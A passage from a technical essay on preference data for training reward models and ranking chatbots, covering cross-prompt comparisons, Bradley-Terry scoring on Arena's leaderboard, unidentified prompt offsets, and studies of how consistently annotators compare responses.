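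Dividing the reward gap by such a distance can cancel the advantage of cross-prompt comparisons. Suppose the distance is 1 for within-prompt comparisons and D for cross-prompt comparisons, and the variance of β times the reward gap is 1 within prompts and 2 across them. Cross-prompt accuracy then depends on a variance of 2/D² instead of 2. At D = √2, cross-prompt labels are right 67.5% of the time, the same as within-prompt labels. At D = 2, they are right only 63% of the time.

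Researchers could test with real annotators whether accuracy depends only on the gap between the two options, as Sun and colleagues assume. Suppose people choose "408" over "398" 95% of the time, and "398" over a weak poem 55% of the time. The gap between "408" and the poem is the sum of the other two gaps, so under this assumption people must choose "408" over the poem at least 95% of the time. He and Natenzon's models allow any figure down to 55%, so a result of 70% would count against the assumption but not against these models.

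The distance in these models also limits how much harder a comparison can become. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains that if x is easy to compare with y, and y with z, then comparing x with z can't be arbitrarily hard, because its difficulty is at most the sum of the other two. Slightly rewording a prompt should therefore add little difficulty, which fits Shen and colleagues' example of changing one word. But getting from arithmetic to poetry takes many such changes, and the difficulties can add up.

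### What the extra correct labels are about

Even if annotators judge all gaps of the same size equally well, part of the gap between pairs from different prompts has nothing to do with the quality of the responses. The difference in reward is

[μ(x₁) − μ(x₂)] + [e₁ − e₂],

where e is the amount by which a response is better or worse than the average response to its prompt. Best-of-n and GRPO use only differences in e. A label can be correct about the total but wrong about e, for example if an annotator rightly prefers a below-average poem to an above-average answer to a dull question.

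In the Gaussian example with τ² = σ², the two brackets have the same variance, so even a perfect annotator comparing across prompts would choose the response with the higher e only 75% of the time. The annotator whose accuracy rose from 67.5% to 72.5% would do so 65% of the time. Within one prompt, the means cancel, and the same annotator would do so 67.5% of the time. An individual cross-prompt label is therefore slightly worse at identifying which response did better for its prompt, and the improvement in accuracy comes from judgments about the prompts.

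The additional information can still be useful. A reward model that learns how average rewards vary between prompts can account for that variation when it learns from other labels, and pooled selection may need the averages. But for a developer who only wants to choose between responses to the same prompt, the percentage of correct labels overstates the benefit.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of how much a label teaches. Shen and colleagues use the Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data determine a model's parameters. For a reward that is linear in features φ, one comparison contributes

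(φ₁ − φ₂)(φ₁ − φ₂)ᵀ p(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the first pair wins. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even contest, 0.20 for a gap of 1 and only 0.05 for a gap of 3. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided choice to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player because everyone knows who will win. Sun and colleagues likewise advise comparing pairs with similar rewards, to keep the estimated gaps stable, although their case for cross-prompt labels relies on larger gaps.

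The other factor is a better argument for cross-prompt comparisons. Pairs with different prompts usually differ in more features, so φ₁ − φ₂ can point in directions that it wouldn't for two similar responses to one prompt. A developer could look for pairs with very different features but similar rewards. In Shen and colleagues' simulations, cross-prompt labels helped most when the selection method favored pairs with nearly equal rewards. Annotators would label such pairs less accurately than pairs with very different rewards. They would also often have to weigh very different qualities against each other, and the economists' models predict the most mistakes in those comparisons.

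## The case for comparing source models

A company that wants a chatbot for its customers buys access to a model before it knows what they will ask, so it can't choose individual responses. People who treat the source model as the unit of comparison think preference data should help the company choose a model. According to Arena (2026), that choice depends on which model is best for the buyer's kind of task and what the task will cost, so Arena lists scores beside costs. On November 22, 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points at about $0.05 per task, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro had 1,481 points at about $0.01.

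Developers also make decisions about whole models, because a developer with several versions has to choose one to release, including its bad answers. According to Arena's *FAQ*, AI companies test many variations of a model before a release, and the site earns money by selling evaluations to them and other businesses.

### One answer is a sample

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the answer in a preference record is one draw from the model's policy. Because future users are unlikely to receive that exact answer, a voter's opinion of it matters to a buyer only as evidence about the model.

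This affects which data are worth collecting. Suppose that half the prompts in the two-model example are arithmetic, so that A wins 65% of the votes overall, and that an evaluator can collect 1,000 votes. With a new prompt for every vote, the estimate of A's win rate has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. If the evaluator draws 10 prompts at random and collects 100 votes on each, with new answers every time, the standard error is 8 points, because the result depends mostly on how many of the 10 prompts are arithmetic. Reusing the same two answers for all 100 votes on a prompt would usually increase the standard error further.

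The rarity of repeated prompts in Arena's data, a handicap for scoring single responses, is therefore an advantage for scoring models.

### From votes to points

Public leaderboards usually score models with a logistic regression that has one row per vote and one column per model. Each row contains +1 for one model in the comparison, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest. With three models A, B and C, the record about 17 × 24 becomes the row (+1, −1, 0) with the outcome 1, because A won. The regression finds the coefficients r that make the recorded outcomes most likely under

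P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(r(B) − r(A))).

This is the Bradley-Terry model with powers of 10 in place of powers of e. Each model's score is then 1000 + 400r, up to a choice of zero point. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* describes the conversion as "purely cosmetic", since it only puts the numbers in the range of Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A gap in points translates into an expected win rate as follows:

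| Gap in points | Expected win rate of the higher model |
|---|---|
| 7 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The base of the exponent matters to anyone who repeats the calculation. LMArena's post uses the ordinary logistic function, with powers of e, and multiplies by 400. Taken literally, that would make a 100-point lead equivalent to a 56% win rate. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing factor of ln 10. The paper describes a contest in which ten AI agents each trained a chatbot, with the results rated by Arena's method. On its scale, A's 65% win rate puts it 108 points above B. The 7-point gap between first and second place on Arena in late November corresponds to a 51% win rate.

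How ties are counted also affects the scale. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) analyzes 1,374,996 comparisons, of which 20.4% were ties. Ties are usually counted as half a win and half a loss. If A gets 50 votes, B gets 30 and 20 are ties, A's win rate is 60% and its lead is 70 points. Dropping the ties raises these to 62.5% and 89 points. Arena also publishes a version of its leaderboard without ties, on which the top model in November 2026 had 1,550 points instead of 1,526.

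Arena's first leaderboard used Elo's procedure, which adjusts two ratings after each game and so gives recent games more weight. This suits chess players, who improve, but not fixed models. The ratings varied so much that Chiang and colleagues began shuffling the votes into 1,000 orders and computing ratings for each. The regression uses all votes at once, so their order has no effect.

### How precise the scores are

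The *bootstrap* is a simple way to measure the uncertainty in the scores. Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 new datasets from their votes, sampling with replacement, and refitted the scores each time. The middle 95% of a model's 1,000 scores is its 95% confidence interval.

For a model with n votes, a rough calculation gives a similar answer. If the contests are nearly even and the opponents' scores are already known, the 95% interval is about ±681/√n points. The intervals that Arena listed on November 18, 2026 are close to this:

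| Votes for the model | Arena's interval | Rough calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 819 | ±21 | ±24 |
| 4,273 | ±10 | ±10 |
| 20,779 | ±5 | ±5 |
| 84,375 | ±3 | ±2 |

An interval of ±3 points corresponds to less than half a percentage point of win rate in an even contest. If the analyst fits a separate score for a response with only one vote, that score is unusable, because raising the winner's score always improves the fit and the best estimate is therefore infinite.

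Ranks can be uncertain even when scores are precise, because many models have similar scores. Arena therefore gives each model a *rank spread*, the best and worst rank that the confidence intervals allow. The leader on November 18 could have been anywhere from first to third, and the model in 100th place anywhere from 87th to 117th. Contests with fewer votes per model have wider intervals. Huang and colleagues had 795 usable votes on 11 models in their first round, or about 145 per model, and the rough calculation gives an interval of ±57 points for that number.

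### Arena's method in late 2026

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the current rules. Publicly available models usually have an equal chance of appearing in a comparison, though Arena adjusts these chances. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to join the leaderboard.

Arena then filters the votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that since July 2025 the site has capped the number of votes it keeps on the most repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. The site also drops conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering, and votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

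The fit gives less weight to each vote on a pair of models that is compared often. Chiang and colleagues want the score to be the one that fits best when every pair is equally common, so that it has a meaning even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong and no set of scores reproduces every win rate. Arena states that its scores therefore "remain unbiased" whatever the sampling rates. This holds for pairs that have been compared, but weighting can't replace missing votes. In the September 2024 data, 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs had votes. For the rest, the expected win rate comes entirely from the Bradley-Terry assumption.

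Until July 2025, Arena calculated its intervals with the bootstrap. It now uses a formula that accounts for the weights and gives nearly the same intervals with far less computing. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* introduced the open-source code that runs the whole calculation.

In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from conversations that users start with a single model. It turns 10% of these conversations into comparisons between two randomly drawn models. The votes favored the model on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression to estimate its size and remove it from the scores. The new votes also changed the prompt mix by adding longer and harder prompts and more coding.

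Pre-release testing can inflate a score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Arena let a few companies test many variants privately and publish only the best. If a developer tests ten equally good variants, each with an interval of ±10, the highest score will be about 8 points too high on average. Arena still allows such tests but marks the score as preliminary until enough votes arrive after the release.

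Since July 2026, a new model can also get a provisional score before people have voted on it. Arena trained a reward model on millions of its votes. To rate a new model, Arena has it answer prompts from real comparisons, converts the difference in reward between its response and another model's into a fractional vote, and adds these votes to the human ones. Prompt offsets cancel because both responses answer the same prompt. For models released after the reward model's training data ended, the resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes.

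In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025) guard against the errors of this kind of shortcut by using a small set of human labels to measure the average error of the AI labels, then subtracting it. In a test on image classifiers, adding AI labels in this way helped about as much as adding 50% more human labels. Arena's published procedure doesn't include this correction, and relies on human votes to correct the provisional score later.

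### Policies as the alternatives

Research on alignment has a parallel idea, in which the alternatives are policies. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, start with P(y ≻ y′ | x), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y′ under prompt x. They define the preference between two policies π and π′ as the average

P(π ≻ π′) = E[P(y ≻ y′ | x)],

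where x comes from a distribution of prompts ρ, y from π(·|x) and y′ from π′(·|x). One policy wins against another if this average is at least one half. With equal numbers of arithmetic prompts and poems, the preference for A over B is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. Researchers estimate the same quantity when they report that one training method beat another in a given share of comparisons, as Wu and colleagues did for P3O and PPO.

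The definition doesn't require scores, and averaging the scores of a policy's responses can give a different answer. Munos and colleagues point out that this can happen even if the Bradley-Terry model describes people's preferences perfectly. Suppose that every response from policy C has a reward of 0, while policy D's responses have a reward of 5 40% of the time and −2 otherwise. D's average reward is higher, at 0.8. But D's good responses win 99% of comparisons with C's and its poor ones win 12%, so D wins 47% overall and people prefer C more often.

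Munos and colleagues then look for the policy whose lowest win rate against any rival is as high as possible:

π* = argmax over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

For a single prompt, this is the maximal lottery that Maura-Rivero and colleagues proposed. If the policy can respond to each prompt independently, the solution for many prompts is a maximal lottery for each prompt. The distribution ρ then has no effect on the best policy, as long as every prompt has some chance of occurring.

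If model A is better at arithmetic and model B writes better poems, a buyer choosing between them can't get both strengths in one model, so the choice depends on how common each kind of prompt is. Training one network can involve a similar trade-off if improving its arithmetic makes its poems worse.

### What the score summarizes

A model-level score depends on the prompts, the voters and the opponents, as well as the model itself. If every pair of models has been compared and has equal weight, the scores rank the models in the same order as their average win rates against all the others, for the same reason that fitted scores for responses follow their Borda scores. Arena's list includes LLaMA 13B, a model from early 2023, so someone deciding between two current models is using a number that partly reflects how each does against outdated models. The two models' direct record against each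 other would be more relevant, but it may contain too few votes to separate them.

Comparing source models also requires deciding what counts as one model. Arena lists Claude Opus 4.6 twice, with 1,503 points at a high reasoning setting and 1,496 without it. Each score applies to a model with particular settings, and a buyer who changes them may get different results.

A single score for each model helps a company that must choose one model for all its customers, or a developer deciding which version to release. It also helps in comparing training methods. Huang and colleagues used such scores to find that eight of their ten chatbots had improved relative to a fixed reference model after the agents trained them further on users' votes. All of these uses require an average over prompts, but the prompts and users should resemble those the model will encounter.

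Other decisions don't require this average. Best-of-n selection and GRPO compare responses to one prompt, whichever model wrote them. A company that can send each request to a different model doesn't need an overall winner either. In the two-model example, it would send arithmetic to A and poems to B, whatever the prompt mix. If it could buy only one, it should choose A when more than a fifth of its prompts are arithmetic, and B when fewer are.

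## What the data can identify under each definition

More votes on a model narrow the interval around its score, but no number of votes can settle a difference between scores that doesn't affect how anyone votes. Data *identify* a quantity if an unlimited amount of data of the same kind would determine it. What votes can identify depends first on which items voters compared. A *comparison graph* shows this, with a node for each item and an edge between any two items that someone has compared.

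### One graph or thousands

With responses as the unit, each prompt has its own small graph, and the record about 17 × 24 puts an edge between "408" and "398". With prompt-response pairs as the unit, all the responses belong to one large graph. Voters compare only answers to the same prompt, so no edge connects responses to different prompts. The graph therefore splits into *components*, which are groups of connected nodes with no path from one group to another, and each prompt has at least one. In LMArena's 2025 release, the 257,000 prompt-response pairs form about 128,000 components of two nodes each.

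Source models are compared repeatedly on new prompts, so they usually form a single connected component even if some pairs are never compared. As few as 128 matchups can connect 129 models, and Arena's September 2024 data contain 3,455.

Each component has one free constant, because adding the same number to all its scores leaves every gap along its edges unchanged. A leaderboard therefore has one free constant, and the pool of prompt-response pairs in the LMArena release has 128,000. In the pool, these constants are the prompt offsets. The proof takes two lines. If r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), then

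r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂),

so r and r′ predict the same votes. Conversely, if two rewards predict the same win probability for y₁ against y₂, the two gaps are equal, so r′ − r is the same number for both responses. Following the edges extends this to every response in the component.

Single-turn training cancels c(x), so the ambiguity does no harm there. It matters when someone ranks or subtracts scores from different prompts, and the usual tests of a reward model can't detect it. *Poolwise* (2026) notes that r and r′ = r + c(x) have the same Bradley-Terry loss, accuracy on pairs and within-prompt rankings, yet the share of reward variance that lies between prompts can take any value from 0 up to just below 1, depending on c. *PerSPL* (2026) gives an example in which a reward model ranks two held-out pairs correctly, so its accuracy on pairs is 100%. But the rejected response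 to one prompt scores 100 and the preferred response to the other scores 1, so its accuracy is 75% if each preferred response has to outscore both rejected ones.

### Ford's condition

A connected graph doesn't guarantee finite scores, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) explains. Ford found the exact condition in 1957. As *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022) states it, however the items are divided into two nonempty groups, some item in the second group must have beaten some item in the first. If each vote is drawn as an arrow from winner to loser, a path of arrows must lead from every item to every other.

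Suppose models A and B have each beaten the other at least once, and both have always beaten model C. The graph is connected, but no arrow leaves C because it has never won. Lowering C's score always improves the fit, so its best estimate is minus infinity. In *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, Butler and Whelan describe the same failure in terms of probabilities, some of which the fit estimates as exactly 0 or 1. Wu and colleagues recommend analyzing the two groups separately in such cases, since the data contain little information about their relative strength.

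Prompt-response pairs with one vote each fail the condition because no vote connects different prompts and, within each prompt, the winner has never lost. Source models with thousands of votes nearly always have wins in both directions, which leaves only the single constant unidentified.

Arena sets that constant by pinning one model's score. Wu and colleagues show that making the scores sum to zero gives the smallest total variance, while a poorly chosen reference item spreads its uncertainty to all the others. If the pinned model had few votes, every other model's interval would widen, although the gaps between those models would be estimated just as precisely as before.

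### Where a network's offsets come from

A trained reward model gives every prompt-response pair a definite, finite score, so something other than the votes must determine the offsets. A reward with two features shows how this happens. Let f be 1 if the answer does what the prompt asks and 0 if it doesn't. Let g be 1 if the prompt is an arithmetic question and 0 if it asks for a poem. The reward is

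r = w f + v g.

Two answers to one prompt have the same g, so v drops out of every comparison. If the answer that does what the prompt asks wins 88% of the time, the votes set w at 2 and leave v free:

| Response | Score if v = 0 | Score if v = −3 | Score if v = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "408" | 2 | −1 | 5 |
| "398" | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| Poem on the requested subject | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Poem on another subject | 0 | 0 | 0 |

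All three columns fit the votes equally well. With v = −3, a poem on the wrong subject outranks the correct answer to the sum. With v = 3, the wrong answer to the sum outranks the poem the user wanted.

The slope of the training loss with respect to v is zero, so gradient descent leaves v at its starting value, which is usually random. A penalty on large weights would move v to 0 whatever people thought of sums and poems, so that wouldn't be evidence that the two deserve the same average score.

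Real networks mix information about the prompt and the response in the same weights, so training can also move the offsets as a side effect. Suppose the last layer receives the two inputs f + g and f, with weights a and b. The reward is then (a + b) f + a g. The votes fix a + b at 2 but don't determine a, which is the offset for arithmetic. Gradient descent raises both weights equally until they sum to 2. If both start at 0, it stops at a = b = 1, and the offset is 1. If they start at a = 1 and b = −1, it stops at a = 2 and b = 0, and the offset is 2. A very small penalty on squared weights would bring the offset to about 1 in either case, though the same penalty gave 0 when f and g had separate weights. The offset depends on the random start, the penalty and how the network encodes its inputs.

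Restricting the form of the reward can make differences between prompts identifiable. If the analyst leaves g out, the votes imply that "408" scores exactly 2 more than a poem on the wrong subject. Under a linear reward, within-prompt votes identify the gap between two prompt-response pairs if the difference in their features is a linear combination of feature differences that occur within prompts. With enough within-prompt votes the estimate will be precise, but they can't test the assumption it relies on, that no feature of the prompt alone belongs in the reward.

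Arbitrary offsets cause trouble when developers combine several reward models. One cautious method uses the lowest score any model gives each response. Suppose one model gives the responses "408" and "398" scores of 2 and 1, while another gives them 101 and 102. The method keeps 2 and 1, so the second model's preference for "398" has no effect. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) solves this with a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair, which pulls every pair's average toward zero. The models then share a zero point for each prompt. However, a pair of excellent answers and a pair of terrible ones both end up centered on zero, so the penalty doesn't make scores comparable between prompts.

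Fixing the average reward over the whole dataset determines even less. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) requires rewards to average zero over a fixed distribution of prompts and responses. Its formulas for the learned reward still contain an unknown function c(x), because one condition removes only one constant.

### What would fix the offsets

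Cross-prompt comparisons add the missing edges. Connecting 128,000 components takes at least 127,999 of them, about as many comparisons as the LMArena release contains, and Ford's condition requires more. Fitting a shared reward function takes far fewer. In the two-feature example, only v is unknown. If voters preferred the poem on the requested subject to "408" 73% of the time, v would be −1, which would determine the offset for every arithmetic prompt. Fewer comparisons are enough only if all arithmetic prompts have the same offset.

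Absolute ratings work differently. If annotators give each response a rating h and the developer trains the reward to match it, the loss is the squared difference between reward and rating. *Poolwise* shows that, for each prompt, the expected loss then contains the term

(c(x) + aₓ − aₓʰ)²,

where aₓ is the reward's own average effect for the prompt and aₓʰ is the effect in the ratings. Any shift away from the raters' average now increases the loss. Ratings therefore identify the offsets, but the result includes the raters' habits. If they give full marks to any correct sum and rarely to a poem, the reward will score sums higher, whether or not they think a correct sum is worth more than a good poem.

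Anchors are a coarser kind of rating. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, assume that people's reward for a response follows a Gaussian distribution with mean r and standard deviation s, both of which can differ from response to response. For each response, they add two yes-or-no labels: whether the reward exceeds a low threshold τ₁, and whether it exceeds a high threshold τ₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the standard normal quantiles of the two probabilities of "yes". Then

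s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁.

With thresholds at −1 and 1, suppose "408" exceeds the lower one 97.7% of the time and the upper one 50% of the time. The corresponding normal quantiles are 2 and 0, so the average reward r is 1 and the spread s is 1. If a poem exceeds the same thresholds 84% and 50% of the time, r is again 1 but s is 2, because opinions of the poem vary more. The thresholds are the same for all prompts, so they put all prompt-response pairs on one scale without anyone having to compare "408" with the poem.

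The benefit depends on where the labels come from. Preference datasets rarely include them, so Fang and colleagues compute them from the scores of another reward model or an AI judge, after subtracting the average score over the training set. If that reward model learned only from within-prompt comparisons, its offset for each prompt is arbitrary and carries over into the labels. Subtracting one average doesn't help, because it shifts every prompt's scores by the same amount. The method beat its competitors on four datasets in which annotators often disagree, including in best-of-n selection and PPO training. But those uses compare responses to the same prompt, so the results don't test whether the anchors put different prompts on a common scale.

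### When the noise differs too

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a gap of 1 produces the same 73% win rate under every prompt. Annotators may be less consistent about poems than about sums. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, allow for this by giving each prompt a noise scale q(x), so that the chance of choosing y₁ over y₂ is the logistic function of

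[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] / q(x).

The votes then identify only the ratio of the gap to the scale. A 73% win rate could come from a gap of 1 with a scale of 1, or from a gap of 3 with a scale of 3. So gaps under different prompts lack the common unit that a network needs to trade off one prompt against another.

Annotators' statements about how strongly they prefer an answer could help separate the reward gap from the scale q(x). The model that Khorasani and colleagues analyze subtracts a known margin m, which represents the strength of preference, from the reward gap and divides the result by q(x). Suppose two comparisons of the same pair of responses have margins of 1 and 2 and give values of 0.5 and 0. These values differ by 1/q, so q and the reward gap are both 2. A single comparison cannot separate the two quantities, and most prompts in the training data have only one distinct pair of responses.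 Khorasani and colleagues therefore fit one function that predicts the scale from features of the prompt, and they don't assume that its output equals the true noise.

The votes determine even less under less restrictive models of annotators. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) lets attention vary between pairs of responses and lets annotators have a default, a lean toward one response that is unrelated to its reward. The log odds of choosing i over j are then β(vᵢ − vⱼ) + η, where v is the reward, β is the attention paid to that pair and η is the default. Any rewards can fit the votes exactly, given the right defaults. For example, if "408" beats "398" 73% of the time, its log odds are 1. A reward that is 1 higher for "398" still fits exactly with β = 1 and η = 2.

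| What may vary | What within-prompt votes identify about rewards |
|---|---|
| Only the rewards | Gaps between connected responses to the same prompt |
| Noise, by prompt | Ratios of those gaps within a prompt |
| Attention, by pair, with no defaults | Which response in a compared pair is better, unless the votes are tied |
| Attention and defaults, by pair | Nothing |

The last row is an extreme case, since nobody thinks defaults are completely unrestricted. But it shows that even ranking two answers to one prompt depends on an assumption about how people choose.

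### Fitting the wrong model

The votes can also be inconsistent with the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. Each win rate implies a score gap of ln 2, so the gaps around the cycle should add up to 3 ln 2. But if each model has a single score, the gaps must add up to zero, so no scores can fit all three win rates. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the same numbers for three responses to one prompt, where pooling annotators who disagree can produce such a cycle.

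The fit still returns scores. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show which ones. Let ω be the true probability that y beats y′ under prompt x, and let p be the probability that the fitted scores imply. Apart from a constant and a scaling factor, the training loss equals

E[KL(ω ‖ p)],

where the average gives each pair of responses a weight proportional to how often the data compare it. Fitting therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preferences, and "closest" depends on who met whom.

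If all three pairs in the cycle have the same number of votes, the best fit gives A, B and C the same score. If A against B and B against C each have ten times as many votes as A against C, the best fit puts A about 0.52 above B and B about 0.52 above C. It predicts that A beats C 74% of the time, although A loses two-thirds of their contests. This is why Arena gives every compared pair of models equal weight.

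Munos and colleagues prove a similar result for responses. If no Bradley-Terry model reproduces the preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on the policy that generated the compared responses. A developer who collects comparisons of a newer model's responses can therefore get different scores for the old responses, even if the annotators' preferences haven't changed.

More data doesn't remove this error. Pukdee and colleagues constructed two artificial sets of preferences with the same best-fitting reward, only one of which followed the Bradley-Terry model. With 131,072 comparisons, both fits came close to that reward, but the average error in the predicted win probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the set that followed the model and 6.6 for the set that didn't.

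With limited data, connectivity also determines how fast the estimates improve. In their error bound, the mean squared error of the estimated gaps is at most proportional to

(complexity of the reward model + a term that shrinks as 1/√n) / λ,

where n is the number of comparisons and λ measures connectivity. When each item has its own score, λ corresponds to the *Fiedler value* of the comparison graph, which is zero if the graph is disconnected and small if a few edges hold it together. For the same number of votes, four models compared only in a chain have less than a third of the Fiedler value that they would have if every pair met equally often. For prompt-response pairs, Pukdee and colleagues measure the variation in rewards only within prompts. If they had included variation between prompts, free offsets would have made λ zero and the bound infinite.

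They also calculated λ for reward models trained on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested on pairs from one of them, UltraFeedback:

| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Average margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

SHP's high connectivity may explain why it beat two datasets with larger margins. But there were only four datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of matching the test.

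Data collection can trade wider margins against connectivity. Many developers generate N responses to a prompt and pair the best with another from the same batch. According to Pukdee and colleagues, a larger N widens the margins, which makes the order easier to learn. It also concentrates the chosen responses near the top, which leaves fewer comparisons among middling ones and lowers connectivity. They recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when labels are cheap.

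### How the list of alternatives changes the scores

Disagreement between annotators is a common reason the Bradley-Terry model fails. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat this disagreement as a case of *hidden context*, meaning anything that influences a vote but isn't an input to the fitted score. They prove that if every pair is equally common, the fit still ranks alternatives by Borda score, or average win rate, whatever the hidden context.

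The unit of comparison determines which variables the fit averages over. If each prompt-response pair gets a score, the fit averages over annotators with different tastes. If each source model gets a score, the fit also averages over prompts and response texts, including tasks as different as arithmetic and poetry.

An answer's average win rate doesn't measure how much people benefit from it on average. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college admissions chatbot learns from the preferences of students, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. If 80% vote against mentioning the grant, the fitted score of the answer that mentions it is about 1.4 lower, however much the other 20% need the information. Fitting a reward to ratings by least squares would recover the average benefit if the ratings measured it.

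Borda scores also depend on which alternatives are on the list, which is why removing green changed the winner in the color example. Adding a near-copy of an alternative can also change the winner. Suppose a prompt asks for a short poem about rain, and the candidates are a rhymed poem, a free-verse poem and a haiku. Of the voters, 55% rank them in that order, 30% prefer free verse, then the haiku, then the rhymed poem, and 15% prefer the haiku, then the rhymed poem, then free verse. Someone then adds a second haiku almost identical to the first, and voters split evenly between the two.

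| Poem | Average win rate before | Average win rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Rhymed | 62.5% | 60.0% |
| Free verse | 57.5% | 66.7% |
| Haiku | 30.0% | 36.7% |
| Second haiku | – | 36.7% |

Free verse moves into first place because it beats haiku 85% of the time, and that matchup now counts twice. No voter has changed their mind, and 55% still like the rhymed poem best.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard fit has this weakness in general. They also tested it on responses to "Describe Paris", using an AI model to simulate three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The reward model gave descriptions of romance the highest average score until they added near-copies of existing answers, after which descriptions of art came first. They acknowledge that ordinary answers to that prompt may not divide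 so sharply by topic, so the test shows that the effect can occur but not how often it does.

Their remedy weights each alternative on the list by the share of all possible alternatives that are closer to it than to any other on the list. Near-copies then split the weight that one of them would have alone. If each haiku counted half, the rhymed poem would rank first again. Halpern and colleagues point out that the result depends on how the analyst measures closeness.

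The embedding inside a reward model also determines which responses count as the same alternative, whether or not the developer intends it to, because two responses with the same embedding must get the same score. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's error into error from merging responses that people distinguish and error from disagreements that no single score can represent. A more detailed embedding reduces the first but can increase the second, because it exposes preference cycles that merging had hidden. In their experiments, an embedding of intermediate size often had the lowest total error.

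Near-copies can occur with any unit of comparison. Among source models, they are versions of the same model. If the three poems were three chatbots with the same win rates, adding a second version of the weakest one would change which chatbot came first. On a list of more than 400 models, one extra version has little effect on any model's average, but if a developer enters dozens of similar versions, other models' averages depend much more on how they perform against that family.

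## Whether judgments across prompts are reliable and useful

Comparisons between responses to different prompts would add the missing edges to the comparison graph, but only if people can make such comparisons consistently. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) tested this with paid annotators in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, then trained a language model on cross-prompt labels. Theirs appears to be the main study of how people compare AI responses across prompts.

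The researchers used two public datasets. TL;DR contains Reddit posts with two summaries each, and Anthropic-Helpful contains open-ended requests with two replies each. For within-prompt comparisons, annotators saw both responses to one prompt. For cross-prompt comparisons, the researchers randomly kept one response to each prompt and matched the resulting prompt-response pairs with one another. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who passed a qualifying test judged 2,000 comparisons for $720, and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) labeled about 50,000 for $100. The workers could call two responses equal. For ChatGPT, the researchers recorded a tie whenever swapping the order of the responses changed its choice.

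The instructions told people to compare how well each response answered its own prompt, not how much each user gained.

### Ranking two rejected answers

In one of the study's examples, a user writes that their dog is scratching but has no fleas, and asks what else could be the cause. One reply suggested dry skin and a bath. Annotators preferred another that recommended a vet, even though it called fleas the most likely cause. In a second example, a user asks for a good chili recipe. One reply claimed to have no cooking experience, and annotators preferred another that asked what kind of chili the user wanted.

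These two votes don't show how the rejected replies compare. When annotators compared them directly, they chose the bath reply over the refusal to help with chili, because the bath reply at least answered the question. Combined with the earlier votes, this implies that the vet reply also beats the refusal, but not whether it beats the reply asking what kind of chili.

Annotators chose one response over the other in 71% of comparisons between two responses that had both won, or both lost, their within-prompt comparisons. Bansal and colleagues conclude that ordinary voting misses real preferences. But these choices may not be reliable, since an annotator who tossed a coin would also choose a response every time. The 71% figure also combines people's choices with ChatGPT's.

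They were more surprised by the comparisons between an earlier winner and an earlier loser. The earlier winner lost 19% of these comparisons and tied 28%, so it failed to win about 48% (the figures are rounded). They take this as evidence that people's preferences depend on the context of the comparison.

Consistent annotators would also produce many such reversals, because a response can win just because the other response to its prompt is terrible. Suppose that two prompts have two responses each, that all four scores come from the same distribution, and that nobody makes mistakes. The earlier winner for one prompt then loses to the earlier loser for the other only if both responses to its prompt score below both responses to the other prompt. This happens in 4 of the 24 possible orders, or 17% of the time. Ties and mistakes make the earlier winner win even less often, so the 48% isn't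 good evidence that context changes people's preferences.

### How often people agree

Agreement between annotators is a better test of reliability:

| Dataset | Kind of comparison | Agreement between people | Agreement between people and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Within-prompt | 69% | 63% |
| TL;DR | Cross-prompt | 62% | 60% |
| Anthropic-Helpful | Within-prompt | 70.1% | 72% |
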